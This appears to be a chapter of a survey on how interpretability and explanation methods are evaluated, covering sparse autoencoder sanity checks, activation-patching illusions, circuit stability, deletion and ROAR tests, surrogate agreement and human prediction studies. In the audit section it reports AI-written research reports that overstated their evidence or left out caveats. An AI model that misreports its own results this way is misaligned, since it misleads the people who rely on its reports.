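In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with the kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to heatmaps. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on three random versions. The first kept the weights from before training. The second replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread, and the third did the same for all weights except the embeddings, the vectors that initially represent each token in the model. They scored the labels of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE.

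They also ran a control in which the labels should fail, giving the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so the same word had a different vector each time. The label scores were close to chance, so the test can at least detect pure noise.

| Measure | Did it separate trained from random models? |
|---|---|
| Label score (fuzzing) | Not in the largest model, where the results overlapped; the gap was wider in the smallest |
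| Label score (detection, a test that asks which texts activate the feature) | Hardly |
| Quality of reconstruction (explained variance and cosine similarity) | Hardly |
| Total activation of the features | In larger models, only for the version with its weights from before training |
| How well the model predicts text from reconstructed activations | No meaningful comparison, because random models predict badly anyway |
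| Entropy over tokens | Yes |

The last measure distinguishes features that respond to one token from those that respond to many. It uses the same entropy that Hedström and colleagues used for heatmaps, but calculates it from the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each token. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as would be expected if later layers represented more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to stay low. One feature from an untrained model responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or Asics shoes. This feature scored well because it is easy to label, but it shows only that the word has the same vector every time.

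Random weights can preserve this kind of structure. If the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z .$$

The directions change, but the short list of active features $z$ stays the same, and an SAE may be able to find it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

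Heap and colleagues found that only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still got accurate labels. They argue that a high average label score does not prove that an SAE has found such features. Their experiments cover one family of models, and earlier studies had more encouraging results. In a 2023 study of single-layer models, label scores did separate trained versions from random ones. SAEs also found much more structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may be a special case because its useful concepts, unlike words, need not be rare.

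### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. One version had fixed random directions in its decoder. Another had fixed random weights in its encoder, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, training could move the decoder's directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. If high scores on the usual metrics meant that an SAE had found the model's real features, the fully trained SAE should have scored much higher than all three.

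| Measure | SAEs with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing (do single features match known concepts?) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (can changes to features make precise edits?) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small, but each version was only partly random, because its other parts could still learn. The third could also change more than a similarity of 0.8 suggests. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost at right angles to any particular feature $f$. Training could move it to $0.8r+0.6f$, which stays within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. The result shows that an SAE can score well on all four measures while much of it is still random, but it does not show that the fully trained SAE had learned nothing.

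In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with the correct number of features. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a popular alternative, recovered 3, although its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

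These percentages may not carry over to real activations, which may be easier or harder to decompose than random directions. But they show that a good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features, and they suggest that the choice of SAE matters a great deal. Heap and colleagues mostly used TopK, the type that did best here, so their result is probably not due to an unusually poor SAE.

Like the labels for BERT's neurons, labels for SAE features can depend on the data. Lee and colleagues cite a feature that seemed to represent a chat model's refusal to answer. Researchers had found it in text formatted as a chat, but it failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web pages.

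### Changing the model to test an explanation

Worked examples are much better evidence if the researchers also change the model and check what happens. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is probably the best defence of this approach. It traces how one of the company's Claude models answers particular prompts and tests each explanation by intervening on the features involved. For example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the study finds features for Texas among the intermediate steps. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

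A mistaken account would be unlikely to predict that particular city, so this is far stronger evidence than a heatmap that looks right. The researchers did choose which cases to present, as they acknowledge, but they also report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only a minority of the prompts they tried. This gives readers a rough failure rate, which papers that show only six good heatmaps do not. However, the people who developed the method also judged whether each insight was satisfying.

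Interventions can mislead as well. A common one is activation patching, which runs the model on one input but replaces part of its activations with those from another. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching a direction can change the output even if the model does not normally use that direction. A made-up layer with two neurons shows how. The first neuron's activation is 0 for prompt A and 2 for prompt B, but the rest of the model ignores it. The second neuron affects the output, but its activation is 0 for both prompts. Suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between the two neurons, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Prompt B's activations, (2, 0), have a component of $\sqrt2$ along $v$. Inserting that component into the run on prompt A gives

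$$(0,0)+\sqrt2\,v=(1,1).$$

The second neuron is now active and the output changes. The researcher might conclude that the model uses $v$ to tell the prompts apart, although the model uses neither neuron to do so.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Both sides accept that the interventions change the output, but they disagree about when such a change shows how the model works without the intervention.

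### How much circuits vary

To find a circuit, researchers usually give each connection in the model a score for its effect on a task. Suppose the task is to complete "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". Let $Y$ be the model's preference for "Anna" over "Ben". The score of a connection $e$ is

$$S(e)=Y\big(x,\,M_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,\,M_e(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the sentence, $x'$ is an altered version in which Anna gives the drink, and $M_e$ is the signal that the connection carries. If the preference falls from 3 to 1 when the connection carries the signal from the altered sentence, its score is −2. Researchers average the scores over many sentences and keep the connections with the largest effects.

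In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested whether this procedure keeps finding the same circuit. They used three small language models and three standard tasks: completing sentences like the one above, choosing the right verb form, and naming a year later than a given one. They drew 100 new samples from each dataset, with repeats allowed, and ran the search again on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either. Two circuits of 25 connections each, with 18 in common, would score 18/32, or 0.56.

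The average over all models and tasks was also 0.56. It rose to about 0.80 when Méloux and colleagues rephrased the prompts or generated new datasets of the same kind. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The search settings mattered even more. For the task with years, two versions of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the same model, with only three connections in common (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the circuits were about equally good, with answers that differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of inputs. A researcher who had tried only one version could have presented its circuit as the mechanism, with a reasonable score to support it.

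For the sentences with names, two versions had only one connection in common. That case is less worrying because both circuits were poor explanations, disagreeing with the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the scores exactly, which they did for the smallest model, a connection's score still typically varied from input to input by about half its average. The fast approximations that most researchers use increased the variation, often to more than the average. The study covers one family of approximations and did not test the method behind Anthropic's cases. It also treats all connections as equally important, so the circuits could have a stable core even if their other connections keep changing.

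### Audits of mechanistic research

In a 2026 position paper, Lin and Liu examined how papers justify claims about causes and argued that these claims depend on assumptions researchers should state. With activation patching, for instance, researchers have to assume that the patch does not switch on a pathway the model would otherwise leave unused. The patch did switch one on in the example with two neurons, and a large change in the output does not show whether this has happened.

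Lin and Liu deliberately chose ten well-known papers, and one person coded them. Five papers treated a good score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires, and three did so to some extent. The other two kept scores and causal claims apart, and both were mainly about the failures of existing methods. Six papers discussed such assumptions in part, but none had a section devoted to them. Lin and Liu do not offer the counts as estimates for the whole field. Even if the sample were random, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with up to 26% of papers in the field having one.

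They then had two people code 30 papers, and again found none with a dedicated section. But the coders saw only the abstracts and basic details such as title and year, so they were almost certain to find none. They also found that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how one settles their disagreements. They agreed only moderately on this question, and less on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The audit gives good reason to think that many prominent papers leave assumptions unstated, but no reliable figure for how many.

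In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a project's report, reruns its code and works through a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, which covers whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The most common fault in the consistency checks was missing statistical significance.

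These totals reveal little about published research, because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects and people only ten. The failures also include missing software packages and errors that a project corrected a few steps later. And the scoring is strict: the agent ran three times, and a project failed a check if it failed in any run. Suppose a checklist has ten items and the agent wrongly fails an item 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, the probability that a faultless project fails at least one item is

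$$1-0.95^{30}\approx0.79 .$$

One AI-written report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it used only the first 20 examples; the full dataset gave 0.72. In a third, disabling the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random parts of the model, which a diagram of the circuit alone would not have shown.

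Human experts used the same checklists and found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and reported 51 that the experts had not. The experts rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but there were only three experts, one per project, and all three co-wrote the paper.

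## Computed tests of explanation quality

The label scores for features and the similarity scores for heatmaps are computed tests. A program calculates them from the model, the data and the explanation, without anyone judging whether the explanation looks right. Such tests cost much less than experiments with people and can cover thousands of explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the tests worked best for kinds of explanation that user studies had already found understandable. Each test measures only one or two of the properties a good explanation should have, so readers need to know which property a paper measured.

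### Twelve properties or seven

Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties and call them Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that proposed a measure or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into a framework called VXAI (evaluation of explainable AI). VXAI has seven properties, five of which correspond to properties in Co-12.

| Co-12 property | Question | Closest VXAI property |
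|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation true to the model? | Fidelity |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Fidelity |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Consistency |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Continuity |
| Contrastivity | Does it set this output apart from others? | Plausibility |
| Covariate complexity | Do people understand the features it uses? | Parsimony |
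| Compactness | How short is it? | Parsimony |
| Composition | Is the format clear? | None |
| Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty? | None |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | None (plausibility covers part of it) |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe? | Plausibility |
| Controllability | Can the user adjust it? | None |

The four properties without a counterpart mostly concern presentation or particular users, and Dembinsky and colleagues wanted only properties that a program can measure. They added coverage (whether every input gets an explanation) and efficiency (how quickly the method runs and how many kinds of model it works on).

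Nauta and colleagues found that papers introducing a method most often tested coherence and output-completeness, which is whether the explanation accounts for the model's output. Correctness, compactness and covariate complexity came next. Most papers with any measurements covered only one or two of the twelve properties.

VXAI divides the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen assess fidelity, its term for faithfulness, and three more partly assess it, while twelve assess plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues counted proposed measures and left out papers that only used an existing one, so these counts don't show that researchers now test faithfulness more often than plausibility. They also warn that one strong measure may assess a property better than many weak ones.

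The frameworks differ most over correctness and completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues merge the two because an explanation that omits important features or adds irrelevant ones misrepresents the model. Nauta and colleagues treat them separately. In their example, a heatmap that marks a single relevant pixel may be correct but is unlikely to account for the output, while one that marks the entire picture accounts for the output but probably gives most pixels the wrong score.

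VXAI also records how far each measure interferes with the model. Some measures need only the explanation or the model's outputs, and others alter the input. A few retrain the model or require a task with a known answer. A researcher can use measures of this last kind to compare methods in general, but the lender can't use them to check whether the explanation it sent to one applicant was correct.

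### Deleting features in order

If an explanation ranks the features correctly, deleting the top ones should change the model's output most. A deletion test removes the features one by one, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the output after each step.

Suppose a spam filter gives the message "Claim your free prize today" a score of 100. The user doesn't know that "prize" contributes 40 points, "free" 30, "claim" 15, "today" 10 and "your" 5. The table shows the score that remains after each deletion.

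| Words deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 100 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Random order (average) | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Reverse order | 100 | 95 | 85 | 70 | 40 | 0 |

A common summary is the average fall over all the steps, known as the area over the perturbation curve. For the correct order it is

$$\frac{0+40+70+85+95+100}{6}=65,$$

compared with 50 for a random order and 35 for the reverse. Five words have 120 possible orders, and only the correct one reaches 65.

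The comparison with a random order is essential because every order ends at zero, so any explanation can produce a large fall. Nauta and colleagues also recommend it because a steep curve is possible only if a few features account for most of the importance. If all five words contributed 20 points each, even a perfect explanation would score 50.

The test also ignores the size of the scores. An explanation that gives "prize" 90 points and the other words 4, 3, 2 and 1 would get the same 65 as the true contributions, provided it ranks the words correctly. Single deletion checks the sizes by removing one feature at a time and comparing each fall with that feature's score. However, it works poorly when features can replace each other. Suppose the filter adds 70 points if the message contains "free", "prize" or both. If both are present, deleting either word alone changes nothing, so single deletion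 would count a high score for either word as a mistake. Deletion in order handles this case better, because removing both words first gives an average fall of 58.3, against 38.3 for a random order.

### Retraining after deletion

The main objection to deletion tests is that the altered inputs look nothing like the training data. A photograph with thousands of grey pixels may get a low score because the network was not trained on such pictures, even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

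Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, so the first network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

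Their solution is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Make a heatmap for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training pictures, and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Deleting the inputs that a good explanation method ranks as most important should make accuracy fall faster than deleting inputs at random. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting, about 1,350 networks in total.

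Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random deletion, although plain gradients had passed the randomisation checks. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of a picture, did worse than a single heatmap. Two variants did far better than random deletion. One squares the heatmaps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

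The problem with retraining is that ROAR then measures the accuracy of networks other than the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose the lender's records contain both yearly and monthly income, and its model uses only the yearly figure. A faithful explanation gives monthly income a score of zero. But if ROAR deletes yearly income, the new model can learn from monthly income, and its accuracy stays the same. An unfaithful explanation that ranks both figures at the top would make accuracy fall sooner and so get a better result.

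Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some information is deleted. But they argue that running the test at several levels of deletion should reveal a sudden drop, and that when accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model. Such a fall is reasonable evidence that a heatmap highlighted useful inputs, but it doesn't help to choose between the two explanations of the lender's model. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds a dataset's key features more than it measures one particular model.

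*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a heatmap covered a bird perfectly, deleting the highlighted pixels would leave a grey hole in the shape of a bird, and the new network could learn to recognise that shape. Accuracy would then stay high, so an excellent heatmap would fail the test.

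ROAR may also reward blurry heatmaps. In an experiment on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that its own method did slightly worse than GradCAM and another method with smooth heatmaps. After the researchers smoothed their heatmaps, their method performed similarly to the other two. Smoothing a finished heatmap can't add information about the network, so something else must have caused the improvement. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD.

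Other researchers keep the original model and try to make the altered inputs more realistic. Nauta and colleagues describe one approach that fills the gaps using a generative network and another that uses values from the original data. Both avoid explaining the wrong model, but a generative network given a beak and feathers may fill in the rest of the bird.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers would not need deletion tests if they knew what the model did. Known-answer tests create this situation by using either a model that people can read or data that follow a rule the researchers wrote.

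In the first version, researchers apply the method to a readable model, such as the lender's scoring rule in the loan example, as if it were a black box. When there are many inputs, they can count how many of the right ones the method finds. If a rule uses income, debt and years in the job, and the method's top three are income, debt and postcode, the method has found two of the three and wrongly included postcode.

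Explanation methods can do badly even on these easy cases. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based methods failed to recover all the features in the true rule as the number of features grew. Methods that score features missed some relevant ones and gave others the wrong weight.

Success on a small readable model may not carry over to a network with millions of weights. A failure is still informative, since there is little reason to trust a method on a harder problem if it can't recover a rule with three inputs. Some methods can't be usefully tested this way, however, such as gradients on a decision tree.

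Researchers can use synthetic data to test explanations of a real network. Nauta and colleagues describe a set of artificial flower pictures in which only colour separates the classes. If the network classifies the flowers correctly, it should be using the coloured area, and researchers can check whether the heatmap marks that area.

But the network may have learned a different rule. Suppose the red flowers accidentally also have longer stems. A network could then classify the flowers by stem length alone, and a faithful heatmap would mark the stems and fail the test. Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting the network's accuracy to support the assumption that it learned the intended rule. Low accuracy would refute that assumption, but high accuracy doesn't confirm it here, since stem length and colour predict the class equally well. A stronger check is to generate 200 more flowers whose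 colour and stem length indicate different classes. If the network classifies nearly all of them by colour, the researchers can rely on their answer key.

Known-answer tests belong to the largest group in VXAI, 119 publications that compare explanations with an expected answer. However, this group also includes datasets in which people marked the parts of a picture or text they considered important. Agreement with such marks measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues add that trivial methods can do well on such data. In photos of animals, a heatmap that always marks the centre will often hit the animal, because photographers tend to put it there.

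### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

When the explanation is itself a model, researchers can compare its outputs with those of the original. For a surrogate $g$ and a model $f$ that both approve or reject applicants, agreement is the share of $n$ applicants for whom they make the same decision:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the decisions match and 0 otherwise. Many papers call this number fidelity. Some instead report that the surrogate and the model are about equally accurate, which is weaker evidence because they could be wrong about different people.

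A surrogate can easily reach high agreement if one decision is much more common than the other. If the lender rejects 90% of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everyone agrees with 90% of the decisions without explaining any of them.

Even when a surrogate's agreement with a model is real, the two may reach their decisions differently. Suppose another lender's model rejects everyone who owes more than £15,000. Of its 1,000 past applicants, 950 either owe more than that and rent their home, or do neither. The surrogate "reject tenants" then agrees with the model in 95% of cases, although the model doesn't use housing status. For this reason, Nauta and colleagues insist that agreement does not measure correctness, and they count it under output-completeness instead. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier one can construct another with the same outputs on all the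 data but arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps. VXAI can't make this distinction because it puts correctness and completeness under one heading.

For someone who only wants to predict the lender's decisions, 95% agreement is enough as long as future applicants resemble past ones. But the surrogate is wrong about the 50 applicants who rent or have debt but not both, and it would be wrong about a tenant who buys a flat in the hope of getting a loan. Testing the surrogate on altered inputs would expose the problem. If the lender's staff switched every applicant from tenant to owner or the reverse, the surrogate would change all its decisions and the model would change none.

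### Conflicts between measures of faithfulness

Deletion and its relatives are all supposed to measure faithfulness, so one might expect them to favour the same explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a small model for which three common measures each prefer a different one. The model has four inputs that can be on or off, and its score is 20 when all are on. Switching off one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. The measures are:

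- Infidelity, the average squared difference between each input's attribution and the fall when that input is switched off. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency, the fall when only the two top-ranked inputs stay on. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness, the fall when the two top-ranked inputs are switched off. Higher is better.

| Attributions for the four inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
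|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Bold marks the best result in each column. The explanation in the top row predicts every single change perfectly, but its two highest-ranked inputs produce a score of only 1 when the others are off. This happens because the inputs work mainly in combination. The scores are invented, so the example shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are.

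Shanklin and colleagues argue that the conflict is not a measurement error. A list of attributions can mean "this is how much the output would change without each input", "these inputs are enough to produce the output" or "the output depends on these inputs". Each measure tests a different one of these claims, and calling an explanation "faithful" does not specify which claim it makes. They argue that the explanation's purpose has to determine this.

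They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants with the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by a version of Shapley values. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley approach assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet if the figure for credit use was wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons, and the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

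Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one makes no difference, as with "free" and "prize" in the spam filter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend no single measure. Their argument is a good reason to choose a measure that suits the explanation's purpose, provided researchers choose it before seeing the results.

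### A comparison of 17 methods on 20 measures

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest experiment discussed here on how often measures conflict in practice, a benchmark called LATEC. It covers 17 heatmap methods and 20 measures: 11 of faithfulness, six of robustness (whether explanations stay stable under small changes) and three of complexity. The data include photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. Altogether, the study examined 7,560 combinations of method, measure, network and dataset, with about 327,000 heatmaps.

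Each measure ranks the methods from best to worst. If the measures of one property agree, a given method should get similar ranks from all of them. If they ranked $n$ methods at random, the standard deviation of a method's ranks would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{n^2-1}{12}},$$

or about 4 places for 14 methods. Klein and colleagues tested whether the actual ranks varied significantly less than this. For images, they did so in a large majority of cases for three methods, including a version of SHAP. For four others, among them DeepLIFT and Gradient × Input, they did so in only about 27% of cases.

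About 10% of cases would pass by chance at the significance level used, so 27% is better than chance but not by much. The test can miss real agreement because it had at most 11 ranks to compare, and only three for complexity. Still, anyone who evaluated DeepLIFT with one or two measures could easily have reached a different verdict with another two. The amount of disagreement depended on the explanation method and hardly at all on the type of network or dataset.

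LATEC also contradicts one of the main results from ROAR. Klein and colleagues found that SmoothGrad and VarGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found VarGrad far better than the methods it builds on. LATEC did not use ROAR, so the difference in measures may explain the contradiction, but the two studies also used different networks and data.

Klein and colleagues propose using many measures, ranking the methods on each, and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, did best by this standard. Reporting the variation is a clear improvement on reporting only the average. But an average rank counts every measure equally, and at least six of the 11 faithfulness measures delete or restore parts of the picture, so a weakness shared by those measures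 would decide the result.

The three measures of complexity agreed almost perfectly, and all of them rated GradCAM's heatmaps as especially complex. To Klein and colleagues, however, those heatmaps looked more compact and less noisy than most. The measures don't account for where pixels are, so they rate ten bright pixels scattered over a photograph as less complex than a single patch of 25 on an animal's head.

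### Testing the measures themselves

Since measures can fail individually or together, researchers have begun to evaluate the measures themselves. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying reliable measures. Nobody knows the true quality of most explanations, so there is nothing to compare a measure with. Researchers can instead check how a measure behaves when conditions change, as *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* later did for the weight check.

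Another way to test a measure is to apply it to a case with a known answer. Hooker and colleagues did this for ROAR with artificial data in which only four of 16 inputs carried information about the label. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted inputs, so an ordinary deletion test would have made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had deleted all 12 useless inputs, or 75% of the total.

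This is convincing evidence that retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs for a simple linear model. It doesn't test the later objections to ROAR, because inputs of 16 numbers have no shapes that could reveal the label. Shanklin and colleagues also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for evaluating heatmaps and found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity.

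### What a number adds to an example

Measuring explanations over a fixed set of inputs includes the failures, which hand-picked examples leave out. It also allows comparison. Most scores mean little without one because, as Dembinsky and colleagues note, few measures have a threshold for a good explanation. For example, the spam filter's score of 65 is informative only because a random order scores 50.

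Numbers lose this advantage when researchers choose the measure after seeing the results. Suppose five equally good methods compete, so that each has a 20% chance of coming first on any one measure. If a researcher tries 11 independent measures, the chance that their own method wins at least once is

$$1-0.8^{11}\approx0.91.$$

Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a paper that reports only the measure on which its method did best has the same fault as one that prints only its best heatmaps. Researchers can also choose the settings, such as how many features to delete and what to replace them with.

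A metric can also measure the same thing the method was built to optimise. A counterfactual search minimises distance, so a short distance mainly confirms that the search worked. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. An independent test would check a property the search did not optimise, such as whether the lender's model still approves the applicant if the new income is £500 higher or the debt £500 lower.

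Examples remain useful for checking computed scores. Three measures of complexity agreed with one another across thousands of heatmaps, but Klein and colleagues discovered what was wrong with the measures by looking at the heatmaps themselves.

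## Tests with people

Klein and colleagues judged by eye that GradCAM's heatmaps were simpler than three complexity measures implied. Finding out whether other readers agree requires a test with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluation into three levels, according to who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

| Level | Loan example | What a good result can establish |
|---|---|---|
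| Application-grounded: domain experts do the real task or part of it | Loan officers look for faulty rejections, with and without explanations | The explanations help these experts with this task |
| Human-grounded: lay people do a simplified task | Volunteers study explained decisions and predict new ones | People can use explanations of this kind |
| Functionally grounded: no people take part | A program counts the rules in each explanation | The explanations score well on a substitute for understanding |

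Experiments with real tasks give the strongest evidence because they test the system in its intended use. However, they take up experts' time, and a result for loan officers may not hold for doctors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the method with explanations that people write for each other. If a loan officer finds eight out of ten faulty rejections with a colleague's notes and five with SHAP values, SHAP may be useful but can't yet replace the notes.

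Tests with lay people are cheaper and can be larger. Computed tests are cheaper still, but the number of rules in a list indicates how well people understand it only if earlier studies have shown that people understand shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept computed tests when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical.

### Liking, predicting and deciding

Studies with people measure at least three outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they can use it to predict the model's output, and whether it helps them do a task better.

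Suppose the lender's model rejects reliable borrowers who are new in their jobs. One loan officer might find the explanations clear but be unable to predict the model's decision on the next applicant. A second might work out the rule and predict every rejection, but accept them all. Only a third officer, who overrules the model when it is wrong, makes better lending decisions. A satisfaction survey would not distinguish between the three.

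### How a prediction test works

In a basic prediction test, participants study inputs and the model's outputs, and one group also sees explanations. Everyone then predicts the model's outputs for new inputs without seeing explanations. If the group that saw explanations earlier predicts better, it learned something about the model from the explanations.

Hase and Bansal (2020) set out several precautions in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. The test inputs must differ from the explained ones, because an explanation can give away the answer. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes a predicted probability. Participants must also answer every question, or a method that applies to only a few inputs would look better than it is.

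A test that asks people to predict a model's outputs should contain as many wrong outputs as right ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, participants who know the subject can predict 90% of its outputs by giving the true answer, without learning anything about the model. In a balanced test, the same strategy predicts only 50%.

Hase and Bansal also ran a counterfactual version. Participants saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for an altered copy of that input.

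### Two large prediction tests

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. After three exclusions and ten repeat tests, they had 39 tests with 2,166 answers. The tests used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students saw explanations from LIME, three other methods or a combination of all four.

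Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for income. LIME raised accuracy for income by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 20.1). A prototype model, which compares each input with a known case, raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (1.0 to 18.1). No other result was statistically significant.

Even these two results are weaker than they look, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, by type of data and type of test. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 would come out significant by chance even if no method had any effect. On the other hand, the intervals are so wide that some of the methods without a significant result may well have helped.

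One failure shows that an explanation can be accurate but useless for prediction. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One method, Anchor, gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The students then had to predict whether the rating would change if the review began "A teary film" instead. Anchor's explanation didn't help, because it applies only when "bittersweet" is present. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers were right.

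The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve prediction. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This range is consistent with a modest link, but such ratings are not a substitute for the prediction test.

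Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six heatmap methods on 1,150 people recruited online. Each person took part in only one condition. Hase and Bansal's students had made their predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have contributed to their gains. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and predicted the network's output for seven new ones. Colin and colleagues summarised the results as

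$$\text{Utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}.$$

A control group got heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the network at all.

| Task | Accuracy without explanations, by round | Best method's accuracy, by round | Best utility | Control group's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a network that relied on the background | 56%, 66%, 63% | 78%, 86%, 84% (GradCAM) | 1.34 | 0.95 |
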